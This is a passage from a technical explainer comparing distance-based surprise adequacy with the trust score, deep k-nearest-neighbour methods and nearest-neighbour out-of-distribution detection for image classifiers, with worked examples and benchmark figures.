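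The experiment's design explains much of the failure. Weiss and colleagues put ambiguous images in the training set so that the ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. Many of those test images probably had an ambiguous training image as their reference point, a short distance away. The same autoencoders generated both sets, which may have made these distances shorter than they would be for naturally ambiguous images. The researchers concluded that surprise scores detect unfamiliar data rather than ambiguity.

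An input almost on a class boundary can score lower than one farther away. We can see this by adding two training points to the six-point example, an A at (2.9, 0) and a B at (3.1, 0), on either side of the boundary at 3. A new input at (2.95, 0), for which the network predicts A, is 0.05 from its reference point, and the class gap there is 0.2, so it scores 0.25. The input q is ten times as far from the boundary but scores 2, because its own-class distance is now 0.4. The score near a boundary depends heavily on where the individual training examples happen to be.

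The experiment doesn't show how DSA would rank ambiguous images that are missing from the training data. A high score for such an image could be due to either its ambiguity or its unfamiliarity. The experiment also doesn't measure distances to the boundary directly. Weiss and colleagues infer from the success of the softmax measures that the ambiguous images were probably near it. Both collections consist of small greyscale images, so the exact figures may not carry over to harder tasks. Still, the results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that a high DSA generally means that an input is near a boundary.

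### Ambiguity and atypicality

Li and colleagues use the terms ambiguity and atypicality for the two properties involved. An input is ambiguous when it fits another class about as well as the predicted one. It is atypical when few of the predicted class's training examples are close to it.

Li and colleagues calculate an ambiguity score and an atypicality score from nearest-neighbour distances in the last hidden layer. When the classes are equally large, the ambiguity score depends on the input's distance to the predicted class divided by its distance to the strongest rival class. The atypicality score depends only on the distance to the predicted class. They measure each distance from the test input to a neighbour of a chosen rank, which need not be the nearest. They then rescale the two scores and combine them, with default weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

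The own-class distance in DSA is a simple measure of atypicality, based on a single neighbour. The class gap is related to ambiguity, but it measures how close the reference point is to another class, not how close the input is. When the gap is small, dividing by it raises the score of every input that shares the reference point, including inputs on the side away from the other class.

A high score can therefore reflect weak support from the predicted class, or merely a reference point in a region where two classes meet.

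In the original six-point example, q is both ambiguous and atypical, because it is far from class A and closer to class B than to A. The inputs r and s are atypical but much less ambiguous. The misclassified input w is neither, because it is close to the training examples of B and far from those of A, so scoring ambiguity and atypicality separately would not reveal that error either.

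## How does it differ from the trust score?

The trust score also divides one nearest-neighbour distance by another, but it measures both distances from the test input. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang et al., 2018) proposed it in the same year as DSA, to help people decide which of a classifier's predictions to rely on. The score is the other-class distance o divided by the own-class distance a. A high trust score supports the prediction, whereas a high DSA marks the input as surprising.

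### How the trust score is calculated

Before scoring any inputs, the tester removes the most isolated training examples, since an outlier can be a misleading nearest neighbour. This filter has two settings: a number of neighbours k and a fraction α to remove. Jiang and colleagues kept k at 10 and chose α for each dataset by trying several values on the training data. The calculation has seven steps:

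1. Group the training examples by their true labels.
2. For each example, find the smallest distance within which there are k examples of its class, counting the example itself.
3. In each class, remove the fraction α of examples for which this distance is largest.
4. Record the class that the network predicts for the new input.
5. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of that class. This is a.
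6. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of any other class. This is o.
7. Divide o by a.

The filter solves a problem that DSA has with stray training examples. In the six-point example, a stray A at (−40, 1) lowered the DSA of the remote input s from 10 to about 0.02. Without a filter, the same stray would raise the trust score of s from 1.1 to 44. With k = 2 and α = 0.25, the filter removes the stray because its nearest other A is 40 away, while each of the three original A's has another A within a distance of 1. The trust score of s then returns to 1.1. A tester could apply the same filter before calculating DSA, but DSA's definition doesn't include it.

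Filtering can also remove valid examples. If only a few people in the training set write their 7s in a certain way, the filter may remove those 7s because they lie in a sparse region of their class. New 7s in that style would then be far from every remaining 7 and get lower trust scores. The program that Jiang and colleagues released offers another filter, which removes examples whose labels disagree with those of many neighbours, but they did not test it in their experiments.

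The trust score doesn't require activation vectors, so it also works for classifiers that aren't neural networks. Jiang and colleagues let the tester measure distances between raw inputs, between activations at any layer, or in some other representation of the data. They also let the tester replace the distance to the nearest example with the distance to several neighbours or to a class centre.

### True labels instead of predictions

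DSA groups the training examples by the network's predictions, while the trust score groups them by their true labels. The seventh training example from earlier, at (2, 0), is a B that the network classifies as an A, so DSA groups it with the As. Adding it lowered the DSA of q from 0.625 to 0.25.

The same addition lowers the trust score of q from 0.6 to 0.2. The trust score groups training examples by true label, so the nearest A is still 2.5 away, but the nearest B is now 0.5 away. The added example therefore makes q less trustworthy, even though it also makes q less surprising under DSA. A low trust score can thus indicate that the network is repeating an error it made on its training set, which DSA can miss.

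However, the trust score depends on the training labels being right. If an annotator marked a training 3 as an 8, new 3s near it will get low trust scores. The density filter may remove the mislabelled image, because it is probably far from the other 8s.

### Trust scores in the six-point example

The table adds the other-class distance and the trust score to the earlier results. It uses the original six training points, without filtering. The network predicts A for p, q, r and s, and wrongly predicts B for w, which is at (4.5, 0).

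| Input | a | o | Trust score (o/a) | DSA (a/b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 0.125 |
| q | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| r | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 0.625 |
| s | 40 | 44 | 1.1 | 10 |
| w | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 0.125 |

A trust score of 1 means that the input is equally far from its predicted class and the nearest other class. If the score is below 1, the nearest training example belongs to another class, so a classifier that copied that example's label would predict a different class from the network. Jiang and colleagues describe their score as a comparison between the network and a classifier of this kind modified by the filter.

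Inputs q and r have the same DSA but different trust scores. The trust score of r is 2.6, while q is the only one of the five inputs with a trust score below 1.

The two scores diverge for inputs far from both classes. If s moves from (−40, 0) to (−400, 0), its DSA rises from 10 to 100, while its trust score falls only from 1.1 to 1.01. As s moves away, the gap between the classes becomes small relative to its distance from either, so the ratio of the two distances tends to 1. An input at (2, 0), midway between the classes, has a trust score of exactly 1. The trust score therefore can't distinguish an input between two classes from one that is far from both, whereas DSA gives them 0.5 and 100.

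This limits a use that *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proposes. A counterfactual explanation is an input altered to show what would have changed the classifier's answer, and it can be unrealistic. The paper argues that trust scores should help find the unrealistic ones, partly because earlier work found the scores useful for detecting changes in the data. A remote input does score lower than a typical one such as p, so a low score can be a warning, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the input.

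Like DSA, the trust score misses the error at w, which has the highest trust score in the table.

### How far apart the two scores can be

If the trust score and DSA use the same activation vectors and class labels, with no filter, they share the own-class distance a and differ only in the other distance, which is o for the trust score and b for DSA.

By the triangle inequality, as before, o and b differ by at most a:

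- b − a ≤ o ≤ b + a

Dividing by a gives limits on the trust score:

- 1/DSA − 1 ≤ o/a ≤ 1/DSA + 1

The trust score is therefore always within 1 of the reciprocal of DSA. For q and r, 1/DSA is 1.6, and their trust scores of 0.6 and 2.6 are at the two ends of the permitted range. If DSA is below 1, we can also turn the limits upside down:

- DSA/(1 + DSA) ≤ a/o ≤ DSA/(1 − DSA)

When DSA is below 0.5, the upper limit on a/o is below 1, so the nearest training example overall must belong to the predicted class. A high DSA doesn't guarantee that the nearest example belongs to another class. For example, s has a DSA of 10, but its nearest training example is an A.

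For very ordinary inputs, the two scores carry nearly the same information. At a DSA of 0.05, the trust score must be between 19 and 21. At 0.5 it can be anywhere from 1 to 3, and at 2 anywhere from 0 to 1.5. So the two rankings can differ most among inputs with high DSA, which are the ones a tester would label first.

How much they differ depends on the direction in which an input departs from its reference point. Take an input at (0, 3) that the network calls A. Its reference point is (0, 1), so a is 2, and the nearest B to that point is (4, 1), so b is 4. The input has moved at right angles to the line joining these two training points, and (4, 1) is still the nearest B. By Pythagoras, o is the square root of a² + b², or about 4.47, and in general:

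- a/o = DSA/√(1 + DSA²)

Here DSA is 0.5 and a/o is about 0.447. The right-hand side always increases with DSA, so both scores would rank all inputs of this kind in the same order. In a large layer, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given line, so the choice between the two scores would hardly matter if inputs moved away from the training data in random directions and the same rival examples stayed nearest. The choice does matter for inputs that move towards or away from another class.

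### The trust score's ratio under the name of DSA

Some later papers use the name DSA for the reciprocal of the trust score. For example, *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, which tests language models that classify program code, measures the denominator from the input, so its ratio is a/o apart from a small constant. If the experiments followed this formula, their "DSA" results are evidence about the trust score's ratio, not about the score that Kim and colleagues defined.

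Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, distinguish the two ratios. They define DSA as the original paper does, then propose three modifications for finding corner cases. By corner cases they mean inputs that the network misclassifies or would misclassify after a small change. The first modification measures the denominator from the input, which gives a/o without a filter. They don't cite the trust score.

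The second modification replaces the nearest neighbours with class centres. The third replaces each neighbour with the average of a small group of training examples around it, 20 in the experiments. Both also measure distance from the input, and both are close to the variants that Jiang and colleagues had allowed for the trust score.

Ouyang and colleagues tested all four versions on the same two networks, so DSA can be compared directly with the inverse trust score. One network classified MNIST digits, and the other classified photographs of metal castings as sound or defective. The table shows the AUROC for detecting misclassified test images.

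| Network and layer | Original DSA | Measured from the input (a/o) | Class centres | Averages of 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first convolutional | 0.942 | 0.966 | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| MNIST, second convolutional | 0.942 | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.988 |
| MNIST, final | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Castings, first convolutional | 0.757 | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.944 |
| Castings, second convolutional | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.959 |
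| Castings, output | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.995 | 0.991 |

On MNIST, measuring from the input improved the detection of errors at every layer. It also raised the AUROC on adversarial versions of the digits by 0.01 to 0.05 for each of four attacks. We would expect this if misclassified digits are more often on the side of their predicted class that faces another class, like q, than on the far side, like r.

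The castings show no such advantage, but they are weak evidence either way. The network classified 97.9% of 715 test images correctly, and with only about 15 errors, a difference of 0.01 in AUROC means little. Averaging over 20 neighbours made a much larger difference on the castings than the choice of starting point. Relying on a single training example, as both DSA and the basic trust score do, may therefore be a greater weakness than measuring b from the wrong place.

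### What the theorem guarantees

Unlike DSA, the trust score has a mathematical guarantee. It concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable class for an input, based on the true probabilities. Even this classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. If 70% of the digits with a certain shape are 4s and the rest are 9s, it labels them all as 4s and is wrong about 30% of them.

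Jiang and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that, with enough data, a classifier agrees with the ideal one wherever its trust score is far enough above 1, and disagrees wherever the score is far enough below 1. The required distance from 1 depends on a margin γ and on an error term that shrinks as the training set grows. If γ is 0.2 and the error is negligible, a score above 1.25 guarantees agreement and a score below 0.8 guarantees disagreement. The theorem gives no guarantee for scores between these values, such as s's score of 1.1.

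A classifier can agree with the ideal classifier and still be wrong. Jiang and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees only that the score can show when a classifier is making an "unreasonable decision", not that it can predict misclassification. Suppose the theorem applied to w, which has a trust score of 9. The ideal classifier would then also predict B, and both classifiers would be wrong, because w is an A in a region where B's are more common.

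The guarantee holds under several assumptions:

- The examples of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The remaining examples are noise, and the filter removes a larger fraction than the noise makes up.
- The dense region of each class has a regular edge and isn't extremely thin anywhere.
- If an input's distance to the dense region of one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to that of another class, the closer class is the more probable one.
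- The training set is large enough, where "enough" depends on the unknown distribution of the data.

The third assumption already implies that relative distance indicates the class, so the proof mainly shows that a finite training set can estimate the distances accurately enough.

The theorem's error bound depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For data that fill the whole space, one term in the bound is proportional to n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of dimensions. With 50,000 examples and all 320 neurons of the MNIST network that Kim and colleagues used, this factor is 0.98, barely lower than its value of 1 for a single example. If the data instead lie near a ten-dimensional surface, the factor is 0.58. The theorem is therefore informative about large layers only if the activation vectors vary in few directions.

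Hidden layers raise two further difficulties. First, the theorem assumes that the training points are a random sample from the same distribution as new inputs. But training fits the network's weights to its training examples, so their activation vectors may be more neatly separated than those of new inputs. Second, when the tester measures distances in a hidden layer, the ideal classifier is the best one that uses only that layer's activations. If the layer produces the same activations for a carelessly closed 4 as for a 9, no classifier using them can tell the two apart.

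*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) builds on this result. It deals with methods that output a set of classes instead of a single one, chosen to contain the true class with a given probability. It uses the trust score to estimate how far down the softmax ranking the true class is likely to be, and cites Theorem 4 as part of the justification.

### The experiments of 2018

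Jiang and colleagues first tested the trust score on five small tabular datasets, using neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They ranked the test examples by trust score and measured how often the classifier was right on the highest-scoring examples and wrong on the lowest-scoring ones. Across the datasets and classifiers, the trust score did better than the classifier's own confidence.

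It also did better than a ratio that ignores the prediction and compares the distances to the two nearest classes. That ratio can show that an input is between two classes, but not that the classifier has picked the more distant one.

The trust score's advantage over softmax confidence shrank as the classifier improved. Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on a small set of handwritten digits and compared the two scores at successive stages of training. The trust score was still ahead at the end.

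The trust score had little advantage over the network's confidence on larger image collections. The networks correctly classified 99.07% of MNIST test images, 95.45% of the house numbers in SVHN and 93.56% of the small colour pictures in CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues concluded that for such data the trust score may offer "little or no improvement" over confidence. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 70.48%, and they called the outcome "essentially a negative result". Measuring distances in different layers or reducing the activation vectors to 20 numbers made little difference.

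They set α to 0, which turns the filter off, in all of these image experiments after finding that other values didn't help. The theorem requires the filter to remove more than the fraction of noise, so it doesn't cover the image scores.

### Later tests against softmax confidence

Other researchers have since compared the trust score with softmax confidence, often as a baseline for their own methods. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) used network designs from the 2018 paper for its main image collections. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a mixture of shallow and deep image networks. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors.

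| Test | Data | Softmax confidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbière and colleagues | MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| | MNIST, convolutional | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| | SVHN | 0.932 | 0.922 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.842 |
| | CamVid | 0.844 | 0.683 |
| Xiong and colleagues | MNIST | 0.905 | 0.964 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.837 | 0.870 |

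Corbière and colleagues found an advantage only for the simplest network. They suggest that distances become less meaningful in spaces with many dimensions, where the nearest and farthest points tend to be almost equally far away. The figure for CamVid, a collection of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel, is very low partly because each training pixel counts as a neighbour and the researchers could use only a small random sample of them.

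The two results for CIFAR-10 conflict. Softmax confidence was much less reliable for the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks that Xiong and colleagues used, so another score had more room to improve on it. Those networks were probably also less accurate, which would make the two results fit the pattern from 2018.

On tabular data, Xiong and colleagues found that the trust score's performance depended on the classifier. For a dataset of letter shapes, the trust score raised the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.958 when the classifier was logistic regression, but did worse than confidence for a random forest and a neural network. A plausible explanation is that logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries between classes, so a nearest-neighbour comparison corrects many of its mistakes. On records of credit card defaults, the trust score did worse than confidence for all three classifiers.

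Broader comparisons have also favoured softmax confidence over more elaborate scores. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that a simple softmax score performed best overall. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate alternatives rarely detect errors better. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a feature distance to two confidence measures lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.923 to 0.881.

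The trust score may work less well when the activations don't clearly separate the classes. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on six medical image datasets and found that none consistently beat softmax confidence. The trust score performed well on four of the datasets but much worse on chest X-rays and microscope images of kidney cells. When Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the activation vectors in two dimensions, the classes were less clearly separated for these two datasets than for the others.

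The kidney cell network was right only about 66% of the time, so a weak classifier doesn't guarantee an advantage for the trust score. The trust score seems to help when nearest neighbours in the chosen space identify the class better than the classifier does, or at least make different mistakes. In Bernhardt and colleagues' tests, the distances came from the network's last hidden layer, and a network that hasn't learned to separate two classes will also place their examples close together. DSA depends on the network in the same way, since it computes both of its distances from activation vectors.

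## How does it relate to deep k-nearest-neighbour methods?

DSA uses both the distance to the training data and a comparison between classes. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), proposed in the same year as DSA in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), uses only the classes of an input's neighbours. A 2022 method uses only the distance to the neighbours.

### How DkNN works

DkNN uses the activation vectors from every layer of a trained network. It compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which depends on their directions but not on their lengths. The procedure has seven steps:

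1. Run every training example through the network, and store its activation vector at each layer together with its true label.
2. Set aside some labelled examples that the network did not train on. These form the calibration set.
3. Run the new input through the network, and at each layer find the k training examples whose vectors are most similar to its own.
4. For each candidate class, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
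5. Make the same count for each calibration example, using its true label as the candidate class.
6. For each candidate class, find the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high as the new input's count for that class.
7. Predict the class with the largest share. That share is the credibility of the prediction. The confidence is 1 minus the second-largest share.

Papernot and McDaniel found the neighbours with a fast approximate search because the early layers of their networks each output tens of thousands of values.

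Suppose a tester looks at five neighbours in each of two layers of a digit classifier, ten in all. Ten calibration images have these counts of disagreeing neighbours: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. A new image has seven neighbours labelled "3" and three labelled "8".

| Candidate class | Disagreeing neighbours | Calibration counts at least as high | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3, 5, 8 | 0.3 |
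| 8 | 7 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Any other digit | 10 | none | 0 |

DkNN predicts a 3, with a credibility of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.9.

Confidence and credibility can differ widely. Suppose a handwritten letter has four neighbours labelled 3 and one from each of six other digits. The count is 6 for class 3 and at least 9 for every other class, so the share is 0.1 for class 3 and 0 for the others. The confidence is 1 because no other digit has any support, but the credibility is only 0.1 because the 3 has little support. Papernot and McDaniel found that confidence was high for most inputs and concentrated on credibility.

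### What the calibration guarantees

Steps 5 and 6 come from conformal prediction, a general technique for converting a score into a share with a known error rate. The guarantee requires that the new input come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. In that case its count for its true label is equally likely to take any rank among all the counts, apart from ties. With n calibration examples, the chance that the true label gets a share of ε or less is therefore at most:

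- (m + 1) / (n + 1), where m is nε rounded down to a whole number

For a cut-off of 0.1 and 750 calibration examples, the limit is 76/751, or about 10.1%. With the ten examples above, it would be 2/11, or about 18%.

Credibility is the largest of the shares, so it can't be lower than the share of the true label. A tester who rejects every input with a credibility of 0.1 or less will therefore reject at most about 10% of ordinary inputs, on average. This limits false alarms but doesn't determine how many unfamiliar inputs the tester will catch.

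A credibility of 0.3 means that 30% of the calibration examples had neighbours that disagreed at least as much as the test input's did, not that the prediction has a 30% chance of being right. The network may have classified all of those calibration examples correctly. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt DkNN for MNIST and measured 98.83% accuracy on ordinary test images, but an average credibility of only 0.66.

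The guarantee does not hold when the new input comes from a different source, as when a digit classifier is tested on a letter, or when someone has deliberately altered the input. DkNN is meant to detect these inputs, but only experiments can show whether it gives them low credibility.

The guarantee would also fail if the calibration examples came from the training set. Each example would be one of its own neighbours, and the network would already have been trained to fit it. The calibration counts would then be too low, and ordinary new inputs would look unusual by comparison.

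Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all inputs, and the false alarm rate may be much higher for a rare class. If a traffic sign has only 40 training examples and k is 75, at least 35 neighbours must come from other classes at every layer, however clear the image is. DkNN could reject nearly every image of that sign while the overall false alarm rate stayed below 10%.

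### DkNN and DSA compared

| | DkNN | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Number of neighbours with another label | Ratio of two distances |
| Training examples used | k at each layer | The reference point and its nearest example of another class |
| Part of the network | All layers | A chosen set of neurons |
| Classes of the training examples | True labels | The network's predictions |
| Output | A share between 0 and 1, relative to a calibration set | A raw ratio with no upper limit |

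The six-point example shows the effects of counting labels most clearly. The next table uses one layer and k = 3. It uses Euclidean distance because cosine similarity is undefined for the training point at (0, 0), which has no direction.

| Input | Predicted class | Labels of the three nearest | Disagreeing neighbours | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | A | A, A, A | 0 | 0.125 |
| q | A | B, B, B | 3 | 0.625 |
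| r | A | A, A, A | 0 | 0.625 |
| s | A | A, A, A | 0 | 10 |
| w | B | B, B, B | 0 | 0.125 |

The count separates q from r, which DSA can't do. But s has full support even though it is 40 units from the nearest training example, because the A's are slightly closer to it than the B's and so all of its neighbours are A's. The misclassified input w also has full support, so this method fails to flag it, as do DSA and the trust score.

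At q, the neighbours disagree with the network's prediction, A. DkNN makes its own prediction from the neighbours, and for q it would choose B, with no disagreeing neighbours and a credibility of 1. A tester checking the network's answer should therefore look at the share for the class the network chose.

Cosine similarity would make the problem with s worse. The inputs r and s lie in the same direction from the origin, so DkNN would treat them as identical however far apart they were. The same is true of p, q and w.

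DkNN is less sensitive than DSA to single bad examples because it uses many neighbours. One mislabelled training image changes a count out of 75 by 1, but it can greatly change a DSA score. However, using many neighbours works less well for rare classes, as with the traffic sign above.

DkNN also uses the same number of neighbours from every layer, however many neurons the layer has. If a tester calculates DSA from all neurons at once, the layers with the most neurons and the largest values can account for most of the distance.

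The choice between true and predicted labels matters near training errors. The seventh training example from earlier, at (2, 0), is a B that the network classifies as an A. A new input at (1.5, 0) is also classified as an A, and its three nearest neighbours are all A's before the seventh example is added. Adding it replaces one of them with a B, so the number of disagreeing neighbours rises from 0 to 1. DSA falls from 0.375 to 0.25, because it treats the added example as another A.

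Calibration is the easiest of the five differences to remove, because conformal prediction works with any score. A tester could calculate DSA for 750 held-out inputs and report the share that score at least as high as a new input. If 15 did, the share would be 0.02. The same limit on false alarms would then apply. Calibration would keep the ranking of inputs the same apart from ties, so it would make a DSA score easier to interpret but would hardly change how well the score separates unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

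### The experiments with DkNN

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (photographs of 43 types of traffic sign). They set k to 75 after trying several values and used 750 to 850 calibration images. Replacing the network's predictions with DkNN's hardly changed the accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

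They then gave two of the networks unfamiliar inputs and compared the average credibility with the average softmax confidence.

| Network | Unfamiliar inputs | DkNN credibility | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 pictures | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

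In their introduction, Papernot and McDaniel summarize these results as a credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for softmax, but credibility is below 10% only on MNIST.

The averages are also hard to compare because the two measures have different scales. Credibility is spread over the whole range even for ordinary test images, while softmax confidence is almost always above 80% for them, so an average confidence of 33% on letters is already far below normal. The averages don't show which measure better separates letters from ordinary test images. That comparison would require each measure's AUROC or a similar figure.

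Papernot and McDaniel also searched the test sets for images that DkNN assigned, with high credibility, to a class other than the labelled one. Many of these images had wrong or ambiguous labels. One was an MNIST 4 that an annotator had marked as a 9.

The neighbours can also help explain a prediction. A well-known image classifier labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images of the predicted class in the last hidden layer, and found basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became tennis players, on green backgrounds like the one in the photograph. DSA finds its reference point with the same search, using one neighbour instead of ten, so a tester can inspect a surprising input's reference point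 in the same way.

The MNIST network alone correctly classified between 0.7% and 27.1% of adversarial examples from three standard attacks, while DkNN correctly classified between 16.8% and 94.4%. Papernot and McDaniel attribute the improvement to the early layers, where many neighbours still belong to the original class. A score from the last hidden layer alone would leave out this evidence. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked DkNN itself, succeeding on 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images, but they judged that the successful changes had usually altered the visible digit or made it ambiguous.

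Sitawarin and Wagner found that DkNN is more vulnerable than these attempts suggested. Small deliberate changes made it misclassify most MNIST images. Rejecting inputs with a credibility below 0.1 caught most of the altered images, but 28% to 43% still passed, depending on the permitted size of the change. The cut-off also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 98.83% to 91.15%, because it rejected many correct predictions. The calibration allows a loss of that size, since a cut-off of 0.1 can reject up to about 10% of ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a more robust warning of adversarial examples than a softmax score.

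### Distance without classes

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, showed that a detector of unfamiliar inputs can do without classes. Their score takes three steps:

1. Divide each activation vector from the last hidden layer by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance from the new input's vector to every training vector, whatever its class.
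3. Take the k-th smallest distance as the score.

The tester then chooses a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of ordinary inputs and treats anything above it as out-of-distribution. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the nearest neighbours are the same ones that DkNN would find by cosine similarity in that layer. Unlike DkNN, Sun and colleagues' method uses the distance to the neighbours and ignores their labels.

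Without step 1, and with k = 3, the six-point example gives scores of 1.12 for p and w, 1.80 for q, 2.69 for r and 40.0 for s. The remote input s again stands out. r scores higher than q because q is close to the B's and the score doesn't take into account that the network classified q as an A.

Step 1, dividing each activation vector by its length, was essential. Sun and colleagues note that familiar inputs tend to have longer activation vectors than unfamiliar ones, and distances between long vectors are larger. For example, (10, 0) and (8, 6) are 6.3 apart although the angle between them is small, while (2, 0) and (0, 2) are only 2.8 apart although they are at right angles. After division by length, the distances are 0.63 and 1.41, so the second pair is now farther apart. On a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this division lowered the false positive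 rate by 61 percentage points. The false positive rate here is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

DSA omits this step. Multiplying all activation vectors by the same number leaves DSA unchanged, but different inputs have vectors of different lengths, and the ratio a/b does not generally correct for that. It may partly correct for it if reference points with short vectors also tend to have small class gaps.

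Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using distance alone. If r is the distance to the k-th neighbour among n training vectors with m values each, the density of the training data around the input is roughly:

- k / (c n r^(m−1)), where c is a constant

The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A large distance means a low density. If unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions, rejecting inputs whose distance exceeds a suitable threshold matches the best possible decision based on the estimated densities. This assumption excludes unfamiliar inputs that land inside a dense region, like the dogs whose activation vectors overlapped with those of cats.

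The next table gives the average false positive rate and AUROC for networks with ordinary training, across five sets of unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% / 0.909 | 67.0% / 0.820 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% / 0.865 | 87.4% / 0.555 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 29.2% / 0.946 | 54.7% / 0.844 |

The k-th neighbour distance had the lowest false positive rate of the scores tested on these networks, although two others had a higher AUROC on ImageNet. A training method that draws images of the same class closer together improved its ImageNet false positive rate to 38.5% and its AUROC to 0.909.

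The best k was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, many more than the single neighbour that DSA uses. Using a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reducing k to 10 gave about the same results as using all the images.

### Recent benchmarks

The k-th neighbour distance is still a strong method, but in 2025 and 2026 it serves as a standard baseline more often than it ranks first. Many comparisons use OpenOOD, a shared set of tests that divides unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which don't. According to *COMBOOD* (2026), nearest-neighbour distance did best on both near and far images in OpenOOD's own evaluation of methods that work on an already trained network. *COMBOOD* proposes a method that beats it in most cases. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also counts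 it among the strongest distance-based methods.

Deep k-nearest-neighbour detection performs well on small images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.906 for near out-of-distribution images and 0.930 for far ones when the training data are CIFAR-10, and 0.802 and 0.824 when they are CIFAR-100.

The results on ImageNet are weaker. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), nearest-neighbour distance had a lower average AUROC than softmax confidence (0.796 against 0.825), but a better false positive rate (51.6% against 57.9%). Its AUROC was higher than that of softmax confidence on texture images (0.885 against 0.833) and lower on the hardest near-out-of-distribution images (0.611 against 0.718).

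Which score works best depends partly on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detectors changed with the type of network and with how far the unfamiliar images were from the training data. They also describe an earlier comparison of 56 ImageNet networks with the same design but different training, in which no detector was best for every network.

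Nearest-neighbour distance can work on a network that has never learned any classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applied it to DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels, and detected unfamiliar images better than with any other general-purpose network it compared. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet's classes made the results worse on three of four datasets. DSA could not be used on the original DINOv2, which predicts no classes.

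### What the class comparison adds

DSA uses classes twice, first to limit the search for the reference point and then to calculate the class gap. The limit often changes nothing, because whenever DSA is below 0.5, the reference point is also the nearest training example of any class. The limit matters for inputs like q, which is closer to a B than to any A.

The success of Sun and colleagues' method shows that neither use is necessary for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The evidence is mixed on whether a class comparison would improve the distance.

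Some of it comes from images that closely resemble the training classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a tropical fish, that an annotator had labelled as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors, not including DSA, on eight networks. On every network, nearest-neighbour distance did worse than two scores based on class averages. The first is the cosine similarity to a class's average vector. The second is a version of the Mahalanobis distance that compares the distance from a class with the distance from the training data as a whole.

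| Network | Nearest neighbours | Similarity to class average | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.541 | 0.665 | 0.742 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.716 | 0.780 | 0.803 |
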